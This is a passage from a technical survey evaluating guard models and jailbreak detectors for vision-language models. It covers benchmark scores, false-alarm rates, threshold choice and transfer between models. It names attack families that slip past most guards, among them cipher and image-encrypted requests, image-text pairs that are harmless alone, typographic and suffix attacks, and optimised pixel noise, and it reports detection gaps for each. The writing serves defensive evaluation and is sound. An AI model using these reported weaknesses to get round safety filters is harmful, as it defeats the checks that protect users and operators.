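| ShieldVLM | 7 billion | Image–text statements, prompts and dialogues | 4,238 labelled pairs |
| SingGuard | 2, 4 or 8 billion | Text, images and answers | About 2.5 million text and 600,000 multimodal examples |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | Text, one image and an answer, in 12 languages | Human-labelled images, existing datasets and synthetic examples |

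On eight image–text benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter SingGuard averaged an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for LLaVAShield, another open guard, 0.50 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.41 for Llama Guard 3 Vision. The SingGuard Team ran this comparison and trained on other portions of some of the same datasets, so their guard had an advantage. LLaVAShield still did better on MM-SafetyBench, at 0.99 against 0.88. The team notes that guards trained on jailbreak templates do very well on benchmarks like this one. MM-SafetyBench also contains only attacks, so a guard could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

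Operators can't assume that a guard will follow an edited policy. When the SingGuard Team changed the active rules, their guard's slow reasoning mode judged 74 percent of inputs correctly, compared with 65 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose VLM of the same size. Singh and colleagues found that reasoning made Nemotron's verdicts easier to inspect but didn't consistently raise F1 on custom policies.

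Singh and colleagues also tested three sets of benign images, covering academic questions, scanned documents and educational diagrams. Nemotron flagged 3.0 percent on average and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.6 percent. Most of Nemotron's false alarms came from documents, which can resemble private records, so an operator whose users upload forms or invoices should measure the false-alarm rate on those separately. Nemotron took 76 milliseconds per image–text input without reasoning, compared with 118 for Llama Guard 4.

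Fewer guard models handle audio and video. Nemotron accepts only one image, so it can't handle recordings or multi-page documents. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate audio and video, ran Nemotron, SingGuard and Shieldstral on tasks that combined text with video, but gave them only the text and used a dedicated guard, SafeWatch, for the video. A few guards cover more formats in one model. OmniGuard takes text, images, audio and video, and GuardReasoner-Omni takes text, images and video.

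### Omni-UBench: attacks, ordinary inputs and blank ones

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these wider guards with a benchmark of 183,977 inputs from 37 datasets, including 22 kinds of jailbreak. The main comparison covers 15 models, some trained as guards and the rest general-purpose models that were only instructed to act as guards.

Each model gets three scores. Safety measures how well the model detects harmful requests and jailbreaks, and utility measures how many ordinary inputs it allows. Reliability comes from two tests on harmless inputs. One pairs harmless images, audio or video with instructions worded like those in known attacks. The other replaces the content with a placeholder of the same length or size, such as a blank image or a silent recording. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so one very low score reduces it sharply.

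For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of inputs each one flagged. A good guard would have high figures in the first two columns and low ones in the rest.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench attacks | FigStep attacks | Benign images, ordinary questions | Benign images, attack-like wording | Masked image inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 (general) | 70 | 90 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (general) | 85 | 99 | 2 | 37 | 0 |
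| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (general) | 93 | 93 | 93 | 79 | 99 |
| OmniGuard-7B (guard) | 35 | 77 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B (guard) | 93 | 95 | 21 | 74 | 0 |
| MultiGuard (guard) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 84 | 79 |

MultiGuard, a small classifier that uses another model's internal vectors, has perfect scores in the first three columns. The third and fourth columns use images from the same benign benchmark, but changing only the wording of the question raised MultiGuard's FPR from 0 to 84 percent. Its perfect scores on the attack sets may therefore depend more on the attacks' stock phrases than on their harmful content. Wang, Chen and colleagues rebuilt MultiGuard on a different base model, so the original might behave differently.

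A more basic failure is flagging masked inputs. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged all the masked text and audio, 99 percent of the masked images and 50 percent of the masked video, for an average false positive rate of 0.87. On MM-SafetyBench alone it would rank above Gemini-2.5-Flash, yet it flags blank images at least as often as attacks. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B is a small general-purpose model, not a trained guard, so its result doesn't show that guards in general fail this way. MultiGuard averaged 0.77, while OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni were at or near zero. Anyone choosing a guard can easily run the same check with a few hundred blank images.

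Training a model as a guard can make it wrongly flag more harmless inputs. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni-30B, a larger general-purpose model, raised its jailbreak score from 68 to 89 out of 100, but it also raised the false positive rate from 19 to 49 percent on masked image inputs and from 25 to 47 percent on attack-like wording.

MiMo-V2.5 had the highest overall score, at 91.9, while the best of the trained guards, OmniGuard-7B, reached 86.0. MiMo has 311 billion parameters and OmniGuard has 7 billion, so MiMo would cost far more to run on every request. OmniGuard's score comes mainly from not flagging benign inputs, and it missed nearly two-thirds of the MM-SafetyBench attacks.

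Some attacks defeat most of the guard models. On average, the models caught 41 percent of requests written in cipher, 43 percent of encrypted requests placed in images, and 39 percent of image-text pairs in which each part was harmless alone. The first two attacks are good candidates for the detectors in earlier sections because encrypted text looks nothing like ordinary use, but the third has no such obvious sign.

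Harmful video without text or audio was also difficult to detect. The average detection rate was 42 percent, compared with 90 percent for audio alone. MultiGuard caught 98 percent of harmful videos but also flagged 55 percent of the masked ones. OmniGuard-7B caught 26 percent of harmful videos, and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 8 percent.

### Who produced the refusal?

A high refusal rate behind a guard doesn't show that the guard did the work, because the VLM might have refused the same requests without it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two contributions. When a guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed refusal message and never queries the VLM. The researchers counted exact matches with that message as guard blocks, and used a language model to identify refusals among the VLM's own answers. The guard's share of the refusals is

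$$\frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}.$$

They tested WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two open VLMs, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, with 100 harmful requests in each condition.

| What the guard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in the image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
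| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The first case is a typographic attack, in which harmful requests are rendered as images. WildGuard, which can't process images, blocked none of 100 such requests. It also blocked none of 200 benign requests rendered the same way, so its output was the same whatever the image contained. GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts images, blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests, whether they were text or images. When each guard was paired with InternVL3, the total refusals were similar, at 91 out of 100 with WildGuard and 100 with GuardReasoner-VL. However, all 91 refusals in the WildGuard system came from InternVL3, while GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 in its system.

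The 99 percent case can't occur in real use, because an operator receives only the disguised request, not the plain one behind it. It can occur in an evaluation, because attack datasets often store both versions and a tester can pass the plain one to the guard by mistake. The researchers examined the code of four other test systems and a widely used benchmark. They found that this mistake would be easy to make, but they didn't find any published result that it had inflated. Evaluators should check which text the guard received.

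The share describes who refused, not how much harm the guard prevented. When the researchers typed the requests plainly, WildGuard blocked all 100 in front of both VLMs, so its share was 100 percent with both. Without a guard, 5 of the 100 attacks succeeded on InternVL3 and 45 on Pixtral, so those are the numbers of harmful answers WildGuard prevented. Its other blocks added no protection, because the VLM wouldn't have given a harmful answer anyway.

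The protection a guard adds can be measured as the ASR without it minus the ASR with it. If the guard either blocks a request or passes it on unchanged, this difference is the share of attempts it blocks that would otherwise have succeeded. For one type of disguise on InternVL3, WildGuard blocked 28 requests and ASR fell from 57 to 48 percent, so only about 9 of the 28 blocks stopped a harmful answer, give or take a few for variation between runs.

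The comparison has to cover each route an attack can take. For requests in images, ASR on Pixtral was 60 percent without a guard, 59 percent with WildGuard and 2 percent with GuardReasoner-VL. But GuardReasoner-VL also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary benign requests in image form, and 81 of 100 benign requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones. On a VLM that already refuses nearly everything harmful, it would add much less protection for the same number of false alarms.

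### What to do after a flag

The simplest response is to block the request and return a fixed refusal. This stops every attack that the guard flags, but after a false alarm, the user gets no answer. Blocking also gives the most power to an attacker who tries to trigger false alarms for other people.

A system can instead answer more cautiously. ECSO, a defence that Zhang, Guan and colleagues also tested, has the VLM check its own first answer. If the answer looks harmful, the VLM describes the image and answers again from the description alone. A benign user still gets a reply, although it may miss visual detail.

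The evidence that ECSO stops attacks is weak. In four tests with disguised requests, it changed ASR by between −7 and +4 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The harmful content in these tests was in the typed text, which the model still used for its second answer, so ECSO may do better when the harm is in the picture.

Sending flagged inputs to a second check reduces false alarms, but it adds some delay and lets through some attacks that the first guard caught. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first guard flags 500 of 10,000 benign inputs and 90 of 100 attacks. If the second check clears 80 percent of the flagged benign inputs and confirms 90 percent of the flagged attacks, the system blocks 100 benign inputs and 81 attacks. Two guards with similar training data may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second would clear fewer false alarms.

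SingGuard has a version of this built in. In its hybrid mode, the guard first gives a one-word verdict and stops if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it goes through the policy rule by rule before deciding. Uncertain "safe" verdicts get the slower check as well as uncertain flags, so the guard can also catch attacks that a quick verdict would have missed, though it can't correct a quick verdict that is confident but wrong.

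The second check can also run after the VLM answers. On Meta's internal tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 62 percent of unsafe prompts with an FPR of 5.2 percent, but 92 percent of unsafe answers with an FPR of 1.6 percent. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who sends a picture of several objects and asks how to buy "this". The request may be impossible to judge until the answer shows which object the VLM took "this" to mean. If the VLM refuses by itself, the guard has nothing to block, and the operator can see the refusal in the record. Any output-side check adds compute and delay.

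If the system logs a flag without acting on it, benign users still get their full answers, but attacks get through. Logging suits uncertain flags and new guards, because the operator can learn the false alarm rate on real traffic before blocking any answers. Helff and colleagues define LlavaGuard's "unsafe" rating as meaning that an image requires further examination, which fits this use, and a written rationale gives the reviewer a starting point. Logs of flagged inputs will include private photographs and documents from innocent users, so the operator needs to limit who can see them and how long the system keeps them.

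An operator can combine these responses by score, for example by blocking anything above 0.95, checking the answer for scores from 0.6 to 0.95, and logging a sample of the rest. Each threshold has its own false alarm rate, and the share of flags that are real attacks also depends on how rare attacks are in the traffic.

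## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

A detector's score leads to a decision only once the operator picks a threshold. The usual procedure starts from the false alarms:

1. Decide what FPR the service can tolerate.
2. Score a set of benign inputs, called validation data, and put the threshold where only that share of them scores higher.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Run the detector on new benign inputs and new attacks, and measure both the FPR and the share of attacks it misses.

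For a tolerable FPR of $\alpha$ and a set $C$ of benign validation inputs with scores $s(x)$, the threshold is

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ picks the score that a share $1-\alpha$ of the inputs do not exceed. With 2,000 inputs and an $\alpha$ of 1 percent, the threshold is the 1,980th score from the bottom, and the detector flags the 20 inputs above it. The formula doesn't involve attacks, so the operator needs them only for the last step. An operator who adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results has turned the test data into validation data, and no longer knows how the detector will do on new inputs.

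The tolerable FPR depends on what happens after a flag. If reviewers can check 1,000 inputs a day out of a million, the detector can flag at most 0.1 percent of traffic. If the system blocks flagged inputs, the effect on users matters more. Someone who sends 50 inputs a day would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm each day at an FPR of 1 percent, and about a 5 percent chance at 0.1 percent. These chances apply only if false alarms fall at random. In practice, false alarms would fall mostly on people whose inputs are unusual, who might get them every day.

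Measuring a low FPR takes many benign inputs. If a detector flags none of $n$ benign inputs, its true FPR could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. An operator therefore needs about 3,000 benign inputs without a false alarm to show that the FPR is below 0.1 percent. Many published tests are far smaller. Jing and colleagues used 60 benign validation pairs for SelfGuard, so one false alarm would add 1.7 percentage points to the measured FPR.

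Validation data from an operator's own logs may contain unlabelled attacks. If 1 input in 1,000 is an attack and the target FPR is 0.1 percent, the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of the logs could consist mostly of attacks. The formula would then place the threshold above nearly all of them, and the detector would miss similar attacks later. The operator should check the highest-scoring validation inputs by hand before setting the threshold.

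### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has a TPR of 99 percent. At an FPR of 20.18 percent, which Jing and colleagues measured for SelfGuard on deliberately unusual benign inputs, the detector raises about 201,600 false alarms and 990 correct ones, so fewer than 0.5 percent of its alarms are correct. At an FPR of 0.1 percent, it raises 999 false alarms, and about half of its alarms are correct. These percentages depend on the assumed attack rate, which each operator would have to estimate for their own service.

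If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, the share of flags that are right, or precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

The table gives the precision for other attack rates, with the TPR still at 99 percent.

| FPR | 1 attack in 100 | 1 attack in 1,000 | 1 attack in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.18% | 4.7% | 0.49% | 0.05% |
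| 1% | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 9.0% |

When attacks are rare, a tenfold drop in the attack rate has about the same effect on precision as a tenfold rise in the FPR. This effect is hard to see in benchmarks because attacks make up much of their data. SelfGuard's 20.18 percent FPR comes from a test with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, where about 83 percent of the inputs it flagged were attacks.

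The bottom row of the table is optimistic, because a threshold strict enough for an FPR of 0.1 percent would usually also lower the TPR. Jing and colleagues report SelfGuard's precision and TPR at five thresholds. Their figures fit a test with 218 attacks and 218 benign inputs, so we can calculate the FPR at each threshold and what the precision would be if 1 in 1,000 inputs were an attack.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 attack in 1,000 |
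|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 33.9% | 74.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 17.4% | 85.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.40 | 98.2% | 13.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.45 | 91.7% | 5.5% | 94.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.50 | 68.8% | 0.9% | 98.7% | 7.0% |

Jing and colleagues describe 0.45 as a balanced choice because it has the highest F1. The formula is

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks flagged, $FP$ the number of benign inputs flagged and $FN$ the number of attacks missed. At 0.45, SelfGuard caught 200 attacks, missed 18 and raised 12 false alarms, so its F1 was 400/430, or 0.93. At 0.50, it was 0.81.

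With 1 attack in 1,000, the order reverses: F1 would be about 0.03 at a threshold of 0.45 and 0.13 at 0.50. The threshold with the best F1 on a balanced test set can therefore be a poor choice for real traffic. The FPR at 0.50 is based on only 2 false alarms among 218 inputs, so the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 3.3 percent.

### What AUROC hides at a low false positive rate

AUROC is also the average TPR across all FPRs from 0 to 100 percent. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of up to 1 percent cares about only a hundredth of that range, and the TPR there can change AUROC by at most 0.01.

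Suppose a detector scores 60 of 1,000 benign inputs higher than every attack and the other 940 lower than every attack. Its AUROC is high, at 0.94, but a threshold with an FPR of 5 percent flags 50 of those 60 benign inputs and no attacks. Lowering the threshold to just below the lowest-scoring attack catches every attack and raises the FPR to only 6 percent.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in detectors that use a model's internal activity. They tested MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on one layer's hidden states), each on four text-only chat models, with a windowed perplexity filter for comparison. The attacks were published jailbreaks from 12 families, none adapted to the detectors. The researchers set thresholds on about 1,000 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts,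 and measured the FPR on 500 others.

The table shows MTK's results, with AUROC and TPR averaged over the 12 families.

| Model | AUROC | TPR at a 5% target | TPR at a 1% target | Measured FPR at the 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% | 2.0% |

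On Llama 3, MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but missed more than four in five attacks at the 1 percent FPR target. The linear probe had the highest TPR of any internal detector at that target, 41.6 percent, also on Llama 3. In the example with a million inputs, a detector with that TPR and an FPR of exactly 1 percent would raise 416 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

The detector with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice for an operator. On Llama 2, the perplexity filter had an average AUROC of 0.574, not much better than guessing, but it caught 17.1 percent of attacks at the 1 percent FPR target, compared with 12.5 percent for MTK. Its measured FPR was also lower. The filter caught every attack in one family and did poorly on most of the rest, so it has a narrow use that its AUROC doesn't reflect. MTK caught more attacks on the other three models.

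Averages over attack families can also hide poor detection of individual families. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20 percent at the 5 percent FPR target. The clearest case is MTK on Llama 2 with SAA, a family of attacks that append a suffix to the request. MTK's AUROC for SAA was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4 percent of these attacks at a measured FPR of 5.4 percent. It caught all of them at an FPR of 7.6 percent.

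An operator could decide that catching SAA is worth the extra 2.2 points of FPR, which would add about 22,000 false alarms per million inputs. But changing the threshold doesn't always help. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 was 0.09, which means it scored these attacks lower than most benign prompts, so any threshold low enough to catch them would flag nearly everything else. Evaluators can distinguish a threshold problem from a scoring problem by reporting both AUROC and the TPR at a stated FPR for each attack family.

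The study has limits for anyone protecting a VLM. None of its inputs contained images. The researchers also adapted HiddenDetect, which was designed for VLMs, and adapted GradSafe for every model except Llama 2. They warn against using the results to rank the detectors, but the gap between AUROC and TPR at a low FPR appeared on all four models.

### Thresholds that fail on different traffic

A threshold keeps its FPR only while benign traffic resembles the validation data. Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds at a 5 percent FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat. MTK's FPR on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6 percent for Llama 3 to 27.2 percent for Mistral. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5 percent.

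Some excess is normal with only 200 validation prompts. The researchers calculated that chance alone could push the measured rate to about 9 percent, but most combinations exceeded that. Sample size wasn't the main cause, because thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK a lower FPR than the Dolly thresholds did.

One likely cause for MTK and the linear probe is that the benign examples they rely on included other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore resembled those examples and scored low, which produced a low threshold. Real users' prompts resembled the examples less, so more of them exceeded the threshold.

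Correcting the threshold also changed the detectors' measured performance. MTK caught an average of 96.5 percent of attacks on Llama 2 with the Dolly threshold, but only 57 percent with the ToxicChat threshold. Much of the apparent performance had come from a threshold that flagged 23.6 percent of real users' prompts instead of the intended 5 percent. A published TPR "at 5 percent FPR" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benign inputs were used to set the threshold.

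Azov and colleagues found similar shifts on VLMs. They set SALLIE's thresholds to keep the FPR at or below 0.1 percent on validation data with more than 15,000 benign inputs, then froze them. On about 1,000 benign test inputs, the FPR on Gemma 3 was zero for images but 6 percent for text, 60 times the limit. On Phi-3.5, another small open VLM, it was 0.5 percent for text and 11 percent for images, the latter 110 times the limit.

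The settings for images on Phi-3.5 help explain the 11 percent. SALLIE compared each image with 11 neighbours at each of eight layers and flagged it if the malicious share reached 0.06, so 6 malicious neighbours out of 88 were enough. Such a low threshold can work if benign images almost never have malicious neighbours, as in the validation data, but a new kind of benign image will trigger a false alarm if it has just six.

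Other detectors did much worse under the same rule. A perplexity filter flagged 33 percent of the benign text inputs, and PIShield, a prompt-injection detector, flagged all of them. A strict FPR limit on validation data therefore doesn't guarantee a low FPR in use. Changes in image quality can also raise the FPR, as noise did for the entropy-gap detector.

An operator can watch for such shifts without labelling every input. When attacks are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms unless the FPR is very low, so the share of traffic flagged is close to the FPR. For example, if 5 percent of inputs are flagged and 1 in 1,000 is an attack, the FPR is at least 4.9 percent. A sudden rise in the share flagged could mean new benign traffic or a wave of attacks, and reviewing a random sample of the flags should show which.

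### How stored examples change what a detector catches

When a detector compares inputs with stored examples, the choice of examples matters as much as the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and drew new reference sets for MTK from the same sources. On Mistral, MTK caught anywhere from none to all of the SAA attacks, depending on the reference set.

They also replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference examples with prompts in the form of SAA attacks, and set a new threshold each time. On Llama 3, this raised the TPR for SAA from 0.2 to 100 percent and lowered the average for the other 11 families from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the TPR for SAA fell from 43.8 to 32.4 percent, and the average for the other families from 47.2 to 9.5 percent. Adding examples of a known attack can therefore weaken a detector, even against that attack. An operator should retest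 every attack family after updating the stored examples.

MTK relies on a random draw, and its published results come from favourable seeds. Tehabsim and colleagues compared the seeds in MTK's released settings with about 50 alternatives. By average AUROC, the released seed ranked first on three models and second on the fourth. The researchers don't speculate about how MTK's developers chose these seeds. Another operator's seed would probably give somewhat worse results, so evaluators should report the spread of results over several seeds.

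### Harmless inputs that resemble attacks

Random samples of traffic may contain few of the benign inputs that most often cause false alarms, so several groups have built test sets of them. Jing and colleagues altered MM-Vet's benign questions by adding instruction templates, making them longer or requiring several steps of reasoning. They used attacks from JailBreakV-28K to measure the true positive rate.

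SelfGuard flagged 20.2 percent of the altered benign inputs and 99.1 percent of the attacks. HiddenDetect, running on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, did worse on both measures, flagging 26.6 percent of the benign inputs and 89.5 percent of the attacks. JailDAM flagged 34.9 percent of the benign inputs and 99.5 percent of the attacks. SelfGuard clearly did best overall, but even its false positive rate is far too high for automatic blocking if much of the traffic resembles these altered benign inputs.

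The next table gives the FPR on Jing and colleagues' benign inputs that share one of SelfGuard's three cues. Each column covers 218 inputs.

| Detector | Image and text loosely related | Safety-sensitive wording | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 3.7% | 18.4% | 6.9% |
| HiddenDetect, 7 billion parameters | 5.1% | 44.5% | 11.5% |
| HiddenDetect, 13 billion parameters | 4.6% | 54.1% | 8.7% |
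| JailDAM | 30.3% | 81.7% | 34.0% |

Every detector raised the most false alarms on inputs with alarming words. HiddenDetect handled loosely related images and role-play almost as well as SelfGuard but flagged about half of the inputs with alarming words, which fits its reliance on a word list. The paper doesn't give the thresholds behind these figures or a TPR for this test. A detector can lower its FPR by raising its threshold, so the differences between input types are more informative than the differences between detectors.

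Zhang and colleagues controlled for this in their test of MTK with text prompts. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5 percent false positive rate on 200 ordinary prompts, then tested it on harmless prompts from OR-Bench that contain alarming words. In a typical prompt, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

MTK flagged 2 percent of these prompts, HiddenDetect 6 percent and GradSafe 9 percent. HSF, a classifier that uses the last layer's hidden states, flagged 32 percent, and SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge the prompt, flagged 55 percent. SelfDefend also caught 99 percent of the attacks, compared with 95 percent for MTK and 38 percent for HSF.

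As in the image test, some of MTK's benign reference examples, here a quarter, came from the same benchmark as the test prompts. When Zhang and colleagues added OR-Bench prompts to the other detectors' training data, SelfDefend's FPR on the alarming prompts fell from 55 to 26 percent with no loss of TPR. HSF's FPR fell only from 32 to 27 percent, and its TPR fell from 38 to 23 percent.

MTK's FPR of 2 percent is a poor guide to its FPR on ordinary traffic. With a threshold set in nearly the same way, Tehabsim and colleagues measured an FPR of 23.6 percent for MTK with Llama 2 on real users' prompts from ToxicChat. The reference set included prompts from OR-Bench and Dolly but none from ToxicChat, which may be why prompts chosen to be difficult caused fewer false alarms than everyday ones.

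In Zhang and colleagues' image test, JailGuard had the highest false positive rate of all the detectors, 44.5 percent on LLaVA-1.6. JailGuard measures how much the model's answers vary, so alarming content may not be the only cause of its false alarms.

Guard models classify inputs by meaning, so they should handle alarming words better, but they also perform poorly when the meaning depends on both the image and the text. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMSafeAware, a benchmark that includes 500 benign image-text pairs in which the image or the text seems unsafe by itself but the combination is harmless. For example, a request to print a book's first chapter might infringe copyright, but not if the image shows a book in the public domain.

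Three annotators independently judged the image, the text and the combination, and the researchers discarded any pair that the majority thought broke this rule. People judged 95.2 percent of the benign pairs correctly. The VLMs of the time did badly, and Claude 3 called 98.9 percent of the benign pairs unsafe.

Newer guards still flag many of these pairs. *Multi2AV-Safety* reports results for six models on the 428 publicly available benign pairs. The best was PerceptGuard, the paper's own guard for text, images, audio and video, which wrongly flagged 182 (42.5 percent). Shieldstral flagged 56.1 percent, SingGuard 68.2 percent and Nemotron 3.5 78.3 percent.

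The benchmark's designers chose pairs that are easy to misjudge, so these rates don't predict how often a guard raises false alarms in everyday use. On 550 easier benign inputs from the same paper, PerceptGuard flagged 8.5 percent. Nemotron averaged 3 percent in its developers' own test. A guard's FPR can be more than 25 times higher on one set of harmless inputs than on another, so a single FPR is of little use without a description of the inputs.

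Rare but difficult inputs can cause most false alarms. Suppose 2 percent of benign traffic resembles the MMSafeAware pairs, and a guard flags 42.5 percent of it but only 0.5 percent of the rest. The overall FPR is 0.02 × 42.5 + 0.98 × 0.5, or about 1.3 percent, and the difficult inputs account for nearly two-thirds of it. A validation set of 200 inputs would contain only about four of them, so an operator who expects medical, legal or security questions should collect extra examples of each and measure their FPR separately, but weight them by their real share of traffic when setting the threshold.

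### What transfers to another model

An operator who changes the protected VLM has to decide which parts of the detector to keep. Azov and colleagues tested this with SALLIE by comparing three levels of adjustment:

- **Shared:** the number of neighbours, the compression, the relative range of layers and the threshold all stay the same across models.
- **Threshold only:** the operator sets a new threshold on validation data and keeps the rest.
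- **Full:** the operator chooses every setting again for the new model.

At every level, the reference examples still have to go through the new model. The table gives F1 on the test data.

| Model and input | Shared | Threshold only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B, text | 0.62 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Gemma-4-E2B, images | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |
| Gemma 3, text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
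| Gemma 3, images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Gemma-4-E2B is the most useful case because Azov and colleagues hadn't used it to choose the shared settings. Setting a new threshold raised F1 on images from 0.68 to 0.98, so the other settings had transferred well. The gain is larger than it looks because attacks outnumbered benign images in this test, so a detector that flagged every image would have had an F1 of roughly 0.7. SALLIE's F1 with the shared threshold was no better than that.

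The text results are harder to judge. PIShield flagged every benign text input and still had an F1 of 0.75, so Gemma-4-E2B, with an F1 of 0.79 on the same inputs, could be a useful detector or a poor one. An operator would need its TPR and FPR separately to tell which.

Gains from a new threshold differed between Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5 because of how Azov and colleagues chose the shared one. They took the lowest value that kept the validation FPR within 0.1 percent on both models. The shared threshold was therefore set by the model that needed the higher value, and on the other model the detector missed attacks that a lower threshold would have caught. For images, Gemma 3 apparently needed the higher value, so a new threshold raised F1 on Phi-3.5 from 0.50 to 0.99 but changed nothing on Gemma 3. For text, the roles were reversed.

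Changing the threshold didn't make SALLIE work well on SmolVLM2. For text, no threshold kept the validation FPR within 0.1 percent, so the researchers used the one with the lowest FPR, and F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.32. F1 fell partly because the shared threshold hadn't had to meet such a strict limit on false alarms on this model. But even choosing every setting again raised F1 to only 0.57 for text and 0.44 for images. An operator who sees this on validation data has to either use a different detector or accept more false alarms and send flagged inputs to a second check instead of blocking them.

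## Testing on unfamiliar attacks and ruling out shortcuts

A good score on one benchmark doesn't show that a detector, even one with a well-chosen threshold, can catch attacks that work differently from those in the benchmark. The detector may also have scored well by responding to an irrelevant feature that the attack images share and the benign ones lack, such as a plain white background.

### Six detectors on five kinds of attack

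Liang and colleagues compared LoD with five other detectors on three VLMs, using five attacks that none of the detectors had trained on. The attacks were HADES; MML and JOOD, which disguise the request by transforming the input; VAJM, which uses optimised pixel noise; and UMK, which adds an optimised text prefix to such noise. The benign inputs were 400 questions about pictures from SEED-Bench. The table shows AUROC on LLaVA-1.6.

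| Detector | MML | JOOD | HADES | VAJM | UMK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.511 | 0.499 | 0.442 | 0.933 | 0.372 |
| CIDER | 0.241 | 0.740 | 0.598 | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| JailGuard | 0.616 | 0.792 | 0.781 | 0.723 | 0.734 |
| GradSafe | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.969 | 0.768 | 0.056 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.453 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.931 |
| LoD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

LoD stayed above 0.999 on every attack and all three VLMs. Every other detector fell below 0.5 on at least one combination of attack and VLM. HiddenDetect was nearly perfect on HADES but failed on MML, and readers who saw only its average of 0.867 on LLaVA would miss that failure.

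The results also depend on the protected model. GradSafe's AUROC for UMK was 0.056 on LLaVA but 0.966 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.875 on CogVLM, so an operator can't assume that a detector that catches an attack on one VLM will catch it on another.

Training on labelled harmful prompts didn't reliably help. A version of GradSafe adapted to ToxicChat did much better than the unadapted version on HADES with CogVLM (0.984 versus 0.542) but much worse on JOOD with Qwen2.5-VL (0.357 versus 0.915). On LLaVA, the two versions' reported figures match to four decimal places on all five attacks, so the paper may have printed one set of results twice.

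LoD appears in two 2025 papers that share a method, core authors and three VLMs. They are best read as versions of one study, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The revised version, from Liang and colleagues, adds a sixth attack based on flowcharts and uses different benign inputs.

Jing and colleagues also found uneven results on newer attack sets. HiddenDetect, running on the larger LLaVA-1.6, had an AUROC of 0.926 on one set from the Ideator benchmark and 0.472 on a harder set from the same benchmark. SelfGuard scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on five of the newer sets and 0.854 on SIUO, where the image and the text are each harmless alone. Its score on SIUO was still well above those of the other detectors.

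### What a score below 0.5 means

CIDER's AUROC of 0.241 means that a random MML attack scored higher than a random benign input in only 24 percent of pairs. The scores did differ between the two groups, but the benign inputs were usually rated as more suspicious.

One possible reason is that CIDER scores an input by how much denoising the image reduces its similarity to the text. When an attack's typed text has little to do with the image, there is less similarity to lose than with an ordinary question.

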